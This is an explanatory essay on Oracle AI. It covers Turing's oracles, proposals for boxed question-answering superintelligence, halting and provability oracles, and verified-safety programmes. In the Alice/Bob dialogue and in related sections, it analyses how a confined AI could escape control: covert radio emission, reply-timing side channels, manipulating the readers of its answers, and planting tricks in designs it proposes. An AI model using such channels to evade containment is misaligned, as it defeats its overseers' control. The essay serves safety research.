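# Oracle AI: what an ideal question-answering system could be asked, and why its use is hard to specify

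## What an Oracle AI is and where the idea came from

An Oracle AI is a highly capable AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The idea began as a proposal for handling a machine much more intelligent than any person, at a time when no such machine was in sight. Most of the theory treats the oracle as an ideal rather than a product.

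An Oracle AI that could design a cancer drug would give chemists the recipe and leave them to test it, which seems much safer than an AI that treats people on its own initiative. Much of the literature concerns how safe this arrangement really is, including whether anyone can specify exactly what a good answer is and what happens once people act on one.

### Turing's oracle

In a computer science paper, the word "oracle" probably has an older technical meaning, which comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. He had described an idealised computer, the Turing machine, and proved that no such machine can decide certain questions about what other machines will do. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), he supposed that there was some way to settle one class of hard questions anyway, "a kind of oracle as it were", and said only of its nature that it "cannot be a machine".

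Turing's number-theoretic theorems are a narrow class of statements. Each has the form "θ(x) = 0 for infinitely many natural numbers x", where θ is a function that turns each natural number into another by a recipe simple enough that the calculation always finishes (Turing required θ to be "primitive recursive", which guarantees this). The claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two has this form if θ(x) is 0 when x and x + 2 are both prime, and 1 otherwise. Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n exceeds 2, can also be written this way. In this case, θ(x) is 0 if no counterexample exists among numbers up to x, and 1 otherwise. If the theorem is true, θ is always 0; if it is false, θ is 0 only finitely often. Turing included both Fermat's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a certain function of complex numbers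 equals zero, in the class. Nobody had proved either at the time.

He then attached the oracle to a computer. His "o-machine" follows a table of rules like any other Turing machine until it reaches one special state. In that state, it passes a formula to the oracle, then moves to one of two other states depending on whether the corresponding theorem is true.

No o-machine can correctly tell, for every o-machine, whether it will go on printing 0s and 1s for ever. Suppose one could. Then another o-machine could run through the list of those that print for ever and print, as its own nth digit, the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit. This new machine also prints for ever, so it is on the list, say in Kth place. Its Kth digit must then be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. So even with an oracle that never errs on one class of questions, there is a harder class that o-machines using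 it cannot answer.

Turing's oracle has nothing to do with intelligence. It accepts questions in one notation, returns one of two verdicts, and is right by definition. An Oracle AI is supposed to take questions about cancer or elections in ordinary language, and someone has to build it. In a comment on *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, a reader objected to the borrowed term because in computability theory it means a black box that instantly computes a fixed function and doesn't involve natural language.

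The objection is fair, but the two meanings have begun to overlap. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes a Turing-style machine that sends queries to an AI system, which may pursue its own goals and consult a changing environment. The machine receives only the reply. The AI system also has a hidden internal state that can change between calls, so the same query may get different answers at different times, which could never happen with Turing's oracle.

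### An AI that only answers

The second meaning grew out of discussions about controlling a superintelligence, and parts of the idea are older than the name. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced two early versions. In 1982 the statistician I. J. Good observed that philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, and wondered whether building an ethical machine had to wait for them. One might instead build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve the philosophical problems. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more pessimistic about confined machines. He argued that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also set him free.

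The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On 11 December 2005, he posted a message titled *Re: Passive AI* to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. He was replying to Michael Wilson, who had described building an oracle as Bostrom's "preferred option", so the idea was already in circulation. Bostrom (2005) wrote that "preferred option" might be too strong, because he had no settled opinion.

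Whoever builds the first very powerful AI must give it some goal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would remake the world according to "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Bostrom suspected that a goal of answering questions, with simple limits on what the machine could change in the world while answering, would be easier to write down. His example was to find "the most accurate answer to the question you can within 5 seconds", using only certain circuits and sources of information, and to deliver it as a ten-page printout.

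The limits in this example matter because a machine with no aim but accuracy has a reason to acquire more computing power. Bostrom mentioned the crude failure in which it turns the universe into "computronium", matter rearranged for computing. The deadline and the fixed circuits prevent this if the machine stays within them. People could then ask for a cancer drug, or for advice on how to build a more ambitious AI, and learn what would probably happen before they did anything irreversible. Wilson worried most that the people asking questions would misuse the machine, and Bostrom agreed that the right to ask would need limits.

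By 2008 people were regularly reinventing the proposal. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) rejected the claim it usually started from, that a machine which only answers questions would not need any goals. His essay also raises a problem for the part of Bostrom's scheme that looked easy, the limits on side effects. If the designers attach an infinite penalty to any effect on the world except through the answers, every action the machine could take incurs it, because a running computer moves electrons and a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on things outside the room. The rule then no longer favours one action over another.

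Yudkowsky admitted that he had picked a silly version of the rule, though one he had heard people propose. A better version would have to specify which effects count, a distinction that does not exist in physics. Bostrom's wording is less vulnerable to this problem because it lists permitted means instead of forbidding all effects. It still works only if the machine and its builders define "these circuits" the same way. Yudkowsky concluded that giving an oracle the right goal was a hard problem in its own right, not that an oracle was impossible. In the comments he added that, because Bostrom thought the concept might matter, he reconsidered it every year or so and asked himself how much safety it would provide.

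Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, developed the mailing-list idea in papers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which cites a 2011 draft of a longer joint paper, describes a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages. Armstrong also sharpened the claim about specification by arguing that libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want to build different values into an autonomous AI before they called it safe, but could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. He compared the two tasks using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A complete description of any group's values is very long, while "stay put and answer accurately" looks short, so a safe autonomous AI should be many orders of magnitude harder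 to build than a safe oracle.

He warned against taking the calculation too literally. Another reason for caution is that the agreement may be partly a matter of wording. Groups that all accept the word "accurately" can still disagree about which answer to a contested question is accurate.

In *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They then examined ways of controlling it and gave some advice on what to ask. Armstrong's companion paper calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, but the joint paper concludes only that they might be safer than an unrestricted AI, and that they remain potentially dangerous.

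Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes oracles from genies and sovereigns, a scheme that Katja Grace (2014) summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of very distant objectives. Armstrong's companion paper already uses all three labels. Under this scheme, a pocket calculator counts as an oracle that is superhuman within a tiny domain. A reader of Grace's post suggested GPS driving assistants as examples of modest genies and self-driving cars as examples of modest sovereigns.

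These types overlap, since people who ask an oracle for a blueprint and then build from it get much of what a genie would have given them. Bostrom held that each type could more or less emulate the others, so the scheme sorts approaches to control and does not rank what the machines could ultimately achieve. He also did not think it was obvious which types were safer. For example, a machine that waits for instructions from a single person depends heavily on that person.

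He also left open how an oracle works internally. It might be an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, as a chess program chooses moves to win. An oracle of this kind would be an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Or it might be a tool with no aims, like a calculator.

### What counts as an accurate answer

Bostrom's 2005 example and Armstrong's argument both depend on the word "accurate", and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out how much that word leaves unspecified. Suppose somebody asks about an election, wanting to know who will win, and the system returns a list of the positions of atoms. The list may be exactly correct, but it doesn't answer the question. To give a name, the system has to work out which features of the world the person cares about and how much detail to leave out, and the wording of the question doesn't specify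 either.

An oracle required to assert only what is strictly true would fail in the opposite way, by answering "undetermined" to nearly everything. Whether "The challenger is popular in the north" is true depends on how many supporters make a candidate popular and on where the north begins, and no forecast of a vote is certain before the count. Useful answers are nearly always approximate, and somebody has to decide which approximations are acceptable. People would therefore still have to do part of the work of telling a machine what they want, which the oracle was supposed to spare them. That part is presumably smaller than the whole, since knowing what a questioner means takes less than knowing everything the questioner values, but it is hard to say how much smaller.

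One response is to ask only questions where nobody can dispute what counts as an answer. A formal specification is a description of what someone wants that is precise enough for a machine to check whether a result meets it. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the specification might require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing as often as before, with no number smaller than the one before it. A few lines of code can check any output against these requirements.

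Proofs can be checked in the same way. A proof checker is a simple program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. To check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, it confirms that the rules permit rewriting 2a + 2b as 2(a + b), and that the result has the form of an even number. The user doesn't need to trust whoever or whatever found the proof, but no comparable test exists for the election question.

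The other response is to train the system instead of writing the definition down. Trainers score what the system does with a number called a reward, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, without anyone having to explain what good chess is. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong wrote that teaching an AI to be safe by reward is much easier than spelling out a goal that would make it safe. But he added that it is much harder to find out what the "messy incomprehensible result" of reward training is really doing than to check that an AI is following a spelled-out goal.

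### Three idealised oracles

Writers on the subject rarely address all these problems at once. They assume some away to study the rest, and which ones they assume away varies, so two people can agree that "an oracle" would be safe while picturing quite different machines.

The most generous assumption about an oracle is that it is correct by definition. This is true of Turing's oracle and of any formal oracle, an imagined device that correctly answers any question written in a fixed mathematical language. Such a device cannot err or deceive, so the only difficulties are writing the question and using the answer. The same assumption can be made outside mathematics. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) first treats an AI as an oracle inside a formal model and then considers whether anyone could build it. Any real system has limited resources, so its builders have already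 made some trade-off about which users it serves.

A perfect predictor is a different machine that takes in data and gives the probability of each possible outcome as accurately as the data allow. It has no goal about which outcome occurs. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay expected forecasting machines to arrive before question-answering ones, but noted that a system that forecasts what it will observe next has no obvious way to take a question in English, so somebody must first recast the question as a forecast.

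In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) built their "Scientist AI" proposal around a non-agentic system of this general kind, which models the world and answers queries from the model. They granted that an AI that only answers queries is an old idea, and that its answers still affect the world through the people who read them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) separates the predictor from whatever acts. Explicit, auditable code or human staff can run searches and make decisions, while the predictor stays "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects a prediction would have do not shape it.

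Bostrom's 2005 message instead gives the example of an agent whose goal is to answer questions well, with a deadline and a list of permitted means. Such a machine chooses answers because they score well against its goal, so the goal has to capture what its designers meant. Yudkowsky pictured a naive attempt producing a universe "tiled with tiny users asking tiny questions" and receiving fast replies that take few resources, an outcome that might score very well under a badly written goal.

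Current usage still does not clearly separate predictors from agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes oracles as systems that may answer at a superintelligent level "but do not pursue goals of their own". It also classes a question-answering language model in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text. Both descriptions can fit one system only if "agent" means a system whose outputs have effects, which is a weaker test than choosing outputs for their effects.

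## What an oracle for formal questions can answer

The formal oracle theorists discuss most is the halting oracle, which determines whether a given computer program would ever stop if it could run without limit. No ordinary computer, however fast, can do this for every program. Even if a program has run for a billion years without stopping, that doesn't show it never will.

Few people care whether a program stops, in itself, but a halting oracle is useful because people can write a program that stops only if a statement they care about is false.

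### Writing a question as a program

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 3 + 5. This program looks for an exception:

```
n = 4
while some prime p < n has n − p prime:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

The program finds 4 = 2 + 2, then 6 = 3 + 3, and continues for as long as each even number is the sum of two primes. It stops at the smallest exception if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and runs for ever if the conjecture is true. The user gives the program to the oracle without running it, and the single answer "it never stops" establishes the conjecture.

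The question can be short. Theorists measure a Turing machine by its number of states, roughly the number of entries in its table of rules. In 2016 Adam Yedidia built a Goldbach machine with 4,888 states, which his supervisor, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. A later version, described in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), has 25 states and has been formally verified in Lean.

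People learn almost nothing from running such a machine. Yedidia's machine was still running after about a day, but Aaronson warned against treating that as evidence for the conjecture. A machine built with the same tools to test whether all perfect squares are less than 5 had needed more than an hour to reach 9, the first counterexample.

The method works for any statement that every whole number has some property, provided that a computer can check the property for one number at a time. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't look like a statement of this kind, because it concerns complex numbers. But Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that it is true exactly when a certain inequality holds for every whole number n from 1 upwards:

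σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · log(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of all the whole numbers that divide n, so σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, and log is the natural logarithm. For n = 6, the left side is 12 and the right side is about 12.83, so the inequality holds. For n = 12, the two sides are much closer, at 28 and about 28.32.

A program can therefore search for an n that violates the inequality and stop if it finds one. The right-hand side has infinitely many decimals, so the program has to work in rounds. In round k it tests every n up to k, using k decimal places, and stops only if the left-hand side is larger by more than the possible rounding error. Any real violation will show up in some round.

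Lagarias also pointed out that any violations would be very sparse and very large. Someone could therefore watch the program for a lifetime without learning whether the hypothesis is true, while a halting oracle would settle the matter at once. *The Unreadable Proof* (Cochrane, 2026) reports on a proof of the hypothesis, built with the AI model Claude, that only computers can read.

### Asking whether a proof exists

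A mathematician might find it more natural to ask whether a statement has a proof. A provability oracle says whether a given statement follows from a fixed list of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, a forum post by the user cousin_it, explains why this oracle and the previous one can each be used to answer the other's questions.

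A user with a halting oracle can find out whether a statement is provable. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and a proof checker can test any string. So the user writes a program that goes through all strings, shortest first, and stops when it finds a proof of the statement. The program stops if and only if the statement is provable, so the user asks the oracle whether it stops.

Suppose the user has a provability oracle and wants to know whether a program T stops. The user asks whether Peano arithmetic proves that "there is a number N such that T stops after N steps". If T does stop, for example after 5,000 steps, there is a proof that writes out all 5,000. An answer of "no" therefore means that T never stops. An answer of "yes" means that T does stop, as long as the axioms don't prove false statements of this sort. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so an oracle for them would answer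 "yes" even if T never stops.

One commenter on the post objected with the example of a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever, but the axioms cannot prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they cannot prove their own consistency. The commenter withdrew the objection after others replied that the method doesn't need such a proof. The oracle reports only that Peano arithmetic does not prove that the program *stops*, and the user concludes that it runs for ever. The user learns this from the absence of a proof, which nobody could establish by searching through proofs one at a time.

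An oracle for Peano arithmetic also reveals everything provable in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation for mathematics, even though ZF proves many things that Peano arithmetic doesn't. The user can write a program that searches for a ZF proof of a given statement and ask the oracle whether the program stops.

### Getting a whole proof from yes-or-no answers

People who learn that a proof exists will probably want to see it. Even if the oracle answers only yes or no, they can get the proof by asking about one piece at a time.

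Suppose the oracle has confirmed that a statement has a proof of at most 10,000 bits. The user asks whether any such proof begins with 0. If so, the user writes down 0; if not, the proof must begin with 1. If the first bit is 0, the next question is whether there is a proof of at most 10,000 bits that begins with 00. Each answer fixes one more bit, and the user runs the proof checker on the string so far to see whether it is complete. After at most about 10,000 questions, the user has the whole proof. Trying every string of that length would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

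The same procedure extracts any witness, meaning a piece of evidence that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a counterexample or a factor of a large number. It also partly protects the user from an unreliable oracle, because a wrong answer along the way produces a string that fails the final check. But if the oracle wrongly answers at the start that no proof exists, the user has nothing to check.

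A few answers can sometimes settle many questions. Suppose a user wants to know which of 1,000 programs stop. "Do at least 500 of them stop?" is itself a halting question, because a single program could run all 1,000 side by side and stop once 500 of them have. Repeatedly halving the range in this way gives the exact number in ten questions. If the number is 612, the user can run all 1,000 until 612 have stopped, and then knows that the other 388 never will.

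The number Ω is the probability that a Turing machine run on random input will stop. *The Omega Device For Computer Scientists*, a joke slide presentation signed "Ronald Reagan", quotes C. H. Bennett's remark that the first few thousand digits of Ω answer more mathematical questions than anyone could write down in the entire universe. To get those answers, the user would have to run programs until the proportion that had stopped matched the known digits, which could take unimaginably longer than the age of the universe.

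### Evidence that anyone can check

Each question about a proof of at most 10,000 bits concerns a finite list of strings, so a computer could answer it by trying them all, and the only obstacle is the time this would take. Much of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, concerns questions like this.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. One NP question is whether a given 600-digit number has a factor below some limit, where the factor is the witness. Another is whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, if n counts towards the length of the question.

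An oracle for NP questions is much weaker than a halting oracle. It cannot directly answer whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, only whether a proof or counterexample exists up to some size. But it is nearly as useful to mathematicians who want proofs they can read, because nobody can read a proof of unlimited length.

Aaronson's *The NP genie* (2018) extended the idea beyond mathematics. His imaginary genie answers only by pointing to ordinary evidence that makes the answer clear to every competent person who examines it, so nobody has to trust the genie. If it offers nothing, the questioner learns that no such evidence exists. Aaronson limited the genie to 1,000 characters of plain English and suggested asking for the location of Malaysia Flight 370, or for a sketch from which experts could settle a famous mathematical problem. He added that a genie that only said "hotter" or "colder"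 during a search would be about as useful, for much the same reason that yes-or-no answers are enough to extract a proof.

Aaronson's readers soon found difficult cases. Ernest Davis asked how anybody who dug up the Ark of the Covenant, one of Aaronson's examples, could verify that it was the Ark. Another reader wanted winning lottery numbers, and someone replied that there can be no convincing evidence about a random draw before it happens. Aaronson then made a rule that anyone proposing a question must explain how to verify the answer, if that isn't obvious. The reader who wanted the lottery numbers later argued that buying a ticket and waiting is no stranger a way to verify an answer than having to dig.

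Davis also proposed asking for the smallest counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis or to the Collatz conjecture. If the genie gave none, any counterexample would be larger than about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, since smaller numbers fit into 1,000 characters. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Aaronson accepted the Riemann question but had doubts about the Collatz one, because checking a counterexample might take an extremely long time. If the sequence kept growing for ever, no finite amount of calculation would show that the number was a counterexample.

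Aaronson's definition relies on the judgment of "every competent person." A proof checker applies fixed rules, but people can agree on a plan that won't work, as another of his readers objected.

### Searching for programs

A witness can also be a program. The user writes some tests and asks for the shortest program that passes them. To get a program that sorts lists, for instance, the user might supply 1,000 jumbled lists with their sorted versions. A computer with unlimited power could run every program up to some length on all 1,000 lists and return the shortest one that sorts them all correctly.

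Asking for the shortest program matters because a program that stores the 1,000 answers in a table would also pass, but it would be useless on a new list. A program that actually sorts needs only a few lines, much less than the table, so the oracle would return that one.

The user should also limit the number of steps the program can take. Otherwise the shortest program might try every possible order of the items, and a list of 20 items has more than two quintillion orders. A limit also rules out programs that never stop, so the search doesn't need a halting oracle, only a computer that completes any finite calculation instantly.

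*The Omega Device For Computer Scientists* considers using such a computer to find an AI by searching for "the shortest program that does X". According to the slides, this can go wrong because the search is itself a short program. If the test for X is short, the shortest program that passes may be one that contains the test and repeats the whole search, which would be useless on an ordinary computer. The slides' remedy is to use tests that are hard to compress, so that a program containing the test would be longer than a real solution. A strict limit on the number of steps the program may take would also rule out one that repeats the search.

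The user still has to write the tests, which is much easier for some tasks than others. The rules of Go are exact, so a user can ask for the program that wins most often against all other programs up to a certain length. To search for a cancer drug in the same way, somebody would first have to write an accurate simulation of the human body.

### Where the halting oracle fails

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A search cannot disprove it, because even a long stretch without such a pair does not show that there are no more. The halting oracle can determine whether there is a pair beyond any given number N, because a program can search upwards from N and stop when it finds one.

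The user could then write a second program that asks the oracle this question for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first "no". This program stops if and only if the conjecture is false. But the halting oracle can't determine whether it stops, because that oracle accepts only programs that don't consult an oracle. Yudkowsky, in *Hypercomputer*, calls a device that could do so a level-2 halting oracle. The oracle Turing described in 1939 has this greater power, since it accepts statements about "infinitely many" numbers directly. Programs that use a level-2 oracle would need a level-3 oracle, and there is no highest level.

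A user with only the ordinary halting oracle could instead test a stronger claim, such as that for every N there is a pair of twin primes between N and 10N. Each range is finite, so a program can search for an exception. If the oracle says the program never halts, the twin prime conjecture follows. If it says the program halts, the conjecture may still be true, with the pairs spread more thinly than the user guessed. The user could also ask whether ZF proves the conjecture.

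A provability oracle cannot settle a statement that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. One example is the continuum hypothesis, which is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all decimals. An oracle for ZF would correctly answer "no" when asked whether the axioms prove this claim, and "no" again when asked whether they prove its negation. The user could add an axiom that decides the matter, but the oracle would not help in choosing it.

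A halting oracle can also give a true answer that no proof in ZF supports. Consider a program that searches the consequences of ZF for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the oracle answers that the program never stops, but by Gödel's theorem ZF cannot prove this. The user then has no ZF proof to extract and must either trust the oracle or accept stronger axioms.

Researchers use the busy beaver numbers to study how short such a program can be. BB(n) is the greatest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine can take before stopping when it starts on a blank tape. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains that proving BB(n) equals some number B requires finding a machine that stops after exactly B steps and proving that every other n-state machine either stops by then or never stops.

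Suppose a machine with k states searches for a contradiction in ZF. If ZF could prove the value of BB(k), it could also prove that the machine has not stopped after that many steps and so never will, which would amount to proving its own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot determine BB(k) or any later value. As Aaronson emphasised, any fixed set of axioms of this kind can prove the values of only finitely many busy beaver numbers.

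The 2016 announcement described a 7,918-state machine whose behaviour set theory cannot settle. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record was down to 432 states by August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, it fell four times and reached 215. People used ChatGPT and Claude to find some of these machines or to check them formally. The smallest machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that somebody used ChatGPT in November 2026 to find a 192-state machine, but that machine searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, a different set theory.

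The true boundary may be much lower. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson considered conjecturing that it comes at 7, 8 or 9 states. BB(6) was still unsolved in November 2026. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, part of the difficulty is a machine called Antihydra, because whether it halts depends on a problem resembling the Collatz conjecture. A halting oracle could settle that in one question, but even with its help nobody could write out BB(6) in full, because the number is known to exceed a tower of powers of ten whose height is itself far too large to write out.

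### Why theorists assume unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky uses "hypercomputer" to mean any imaginary device that answers precise questions that no finite computer, however large, could answer. He thought it exceptionally unlikely that the physical universe contains one. The term is meant for thought experiments in which people imagine running an impossible program on a hypercomputer and work out what would happen.

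Imagining a computer with unlimited power separates the difficulty of stating what we want from the machine's difficulty in finding a way to do it. When a real program performs badly, it is often hard to tell whether the goal was wrong or the search was too weak. With unlimited computing power the search cannot be too weak, so any failure comes from the question. If nobody can write a program that would produce a good cancer drug even on such a computer, faster chips alone won't solve the problem.

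How badly the assumption can mislead depends on which device one imagines. Searching for a proof of limited length, or for a program with a limit on its steps, is an ordinary calculation that takes far too long. A bigger computer gets further through it, so conclusions about the ideal search partly apply to real ones. A halting oracle is different because a bigger computer can run a program for longer but still has no general way to tell that the program will never stop.

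## How much answers to mathematical questions are worth

An oracle that accepts only formal questions avoids disputes about what counts as an answer, and it may be the safest kind to build. Yudkowsky doubted that it would do much good. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, which Yudkowsky wrote with others, is a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice answers each objection by restricting the machine further, until Bob's only complaint is that nobody would have a use for it.

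### Restricting the machine until it is safe

Bob's first worry is the machine's goals. If the designers make a mistake and the AI wants something besides answering questions, it won't help that they meant to build an oracle. Alice thinks this goal must at least be easier to get right than others. Bob asks how much easier, because choosing an oracle also means giving up a lot of power. A genie, which carries out commands, could build nanotechnology and use it to stop other AIs from becoming superintelligent. Bob thinks the world needs something that decisive, so he wouldn't trade a genie for an oracle that was only 0.01% safer. People could ask the oracle for the code of a genie, but an oracle used that way would be no easier to build safely than the genie.

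Alice then proposes to seal the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that currents in the computer's transistors also give off radio waves, which the AI might learn to control. Alice adds three layers of simulation, so the AI knows nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that the AI could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice won't tell it that people exist, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code.

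Next, Alice limits the answer to a few bits. Bob objects that the AI could send more information through its timing. If it can reply at any second within an hour, its choice among 3,600 moments carries nearly 12 extra bits. So Alice fixes the time of the reply.

Bob asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies is more likely to get the world safely past the danger from AI. A single-bit answer is enough to do harm here, because an AI with bad goals could name the policy that leads to a hostile AI. Alice doubts that it could coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet, but Bob is sure it could.

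In her last version, the AI outputs only proofs, in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, of theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier reads each proof, outputs 1 or 0, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this "might actually work".

Nobody sees the proof, so the AI can't use it to persuade anyone. If the verifier and the axioms are sound, the verifier can't output 1 for a false theorem. But a 0 might mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it chose to withhold one, so anyone who acts on a 0 has to trust the AI.

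### Why Bob calls the result useless

Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. She replies that the machine could advance mathematics further than people could in two hundred years.

Bob answers from experience at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to study the theory of safe AI. Most of the work there is thinking up theorems. Researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want but not whether it is true, and Bob says this situation has never lasted more than about a week. If they had owned the magic box from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by only a week or a month.

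Alice therefore asks whether the AI could suggest theorems as well. It might show people the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors and be confident that they will keep its goals. Bob finds this alarming. The AI would be proposing a design for future AIs with a proof about it, and the proof could be valid even if the design contained a trick that the theorem didn't cover. The AI would also have a rich communication channel again, since choosing one theorem from a million conveys about 20 bits, and people would be planning to build whatever the AI described.

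"Useless" is too strong unless one shares Bob's standard that an invention is useful only if it decisively reduces the danger from AI. Most of science would fail that standard. His evidence also comes from one small field that was still looking for its basic concepts, whereas engineers often know exactly what they want to prove, such as that a program never reveals a password to somebody who hasn't logged in.

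### Twenty suggested uses

The 2023 forum post *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* replied to the claim that mathematical provers would not help with AI alignment at all. It described a hypothetical oracle that takes a problem stated about as carefully as one in a mathematics olympiad, translates it into a formal specification, proves it and writes a readable summary. The oracle would also handle requests of the form "find X such that X has property Y".

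The twenty suggestions include finding a provably secure encryption scheme, designing the best possible computer chip, and determining whether God exists. Another is to acquire six million dollars, presumably by winning the Millennium Prizes, which are worth $1 million each, and donate it. One suggestion is to solve alignment by defining an AI as aligned if simulations of all living people would agree that it is, given unlimited time to study the world it created.

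Commenters objected that most of these aren't mathematical statements. One couldn't see how proving a theorem could make money on the stock market, unless somebody sold a contract that paid out when a proof appeared. The same commenter noted that people had worked for years on a formal specification for another item, the "diamond" problem of specifying an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, and that an AI able to write one would be much more than a theorem prover. Others pointed out that a theorem prover normally receives a statement that somebody has already formalised, whereas the imagined oracle was also assumed to do the formalising, which is the hardest part.

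The author replied that the list was never meant to be practical, and estimated that systems built before the singularity could handle only two or three of the items. One commenter thought the easiest item was the chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", if somebody could formalise those words, while the author would have guessed the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is easier to state, but the post's only argument for its usefulness is that a proof would probably bring new mathematics, some of which might help. So the list doesn't refute Bob, because few of its items are both well defined and directly useful.

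### Proofs about a model of the world

A more serious reply is to ask for a proof that a machine somebody wants to use won't cause a particular kind of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or some comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification whatever inputs it receives, as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

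Suppose a controller has to keep a 100-litre tank from overflowing. In the world model, at most 2 litres flow in each minute, and an open drain removes 3. The controller checks the level once a minute and opens the drain whenever it finds 90 litres or more. If the level is below 90 at one check, it can't exceed 92 at the next. Once a check finds 90 litres or more, the drain opens and the level falls by at least a litre a minute. A tank that starts below 90 litres therefore never overflows.

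That theorem is about the model, so if a flood brings in 5 litres a minute, the real tank will overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted models to exaggerate possible effects where feasible. An engineer who put 5 litres a minute into the model would find that the proof no longer works, and would learn before the flood that the drain is too small.

This answers Bob's complaint about choosing theorems, since the engineer knows what the tank must not do. It only partly answers his worry about rich output. An untrusted AI might design the controller, which is a complicated object, but the controller has to come with a proof. A hidden trick would therefore have to exploit something that the model or the specification leaves out. Little is left out for a tank, but a model of people reading an AI's advice would leave out a great deal.

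*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of guarantee among its research areas, but it says that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". It also gives an example of knowledge that is hard to put into verified code. A physicist can usually program a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

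The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a practical trial of the approach, a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". It changed course before it tested the main idea.

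In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped a competition to fund specialised machine-learning work because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. He added that he would probably not have selected any team. The money went to tools for modelling and proof instead. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems rely on.

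In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. As the new director, she made cybersecurity the first focus. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, though existing projects would run to completion. ARIA said that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get equally capable AI without one.

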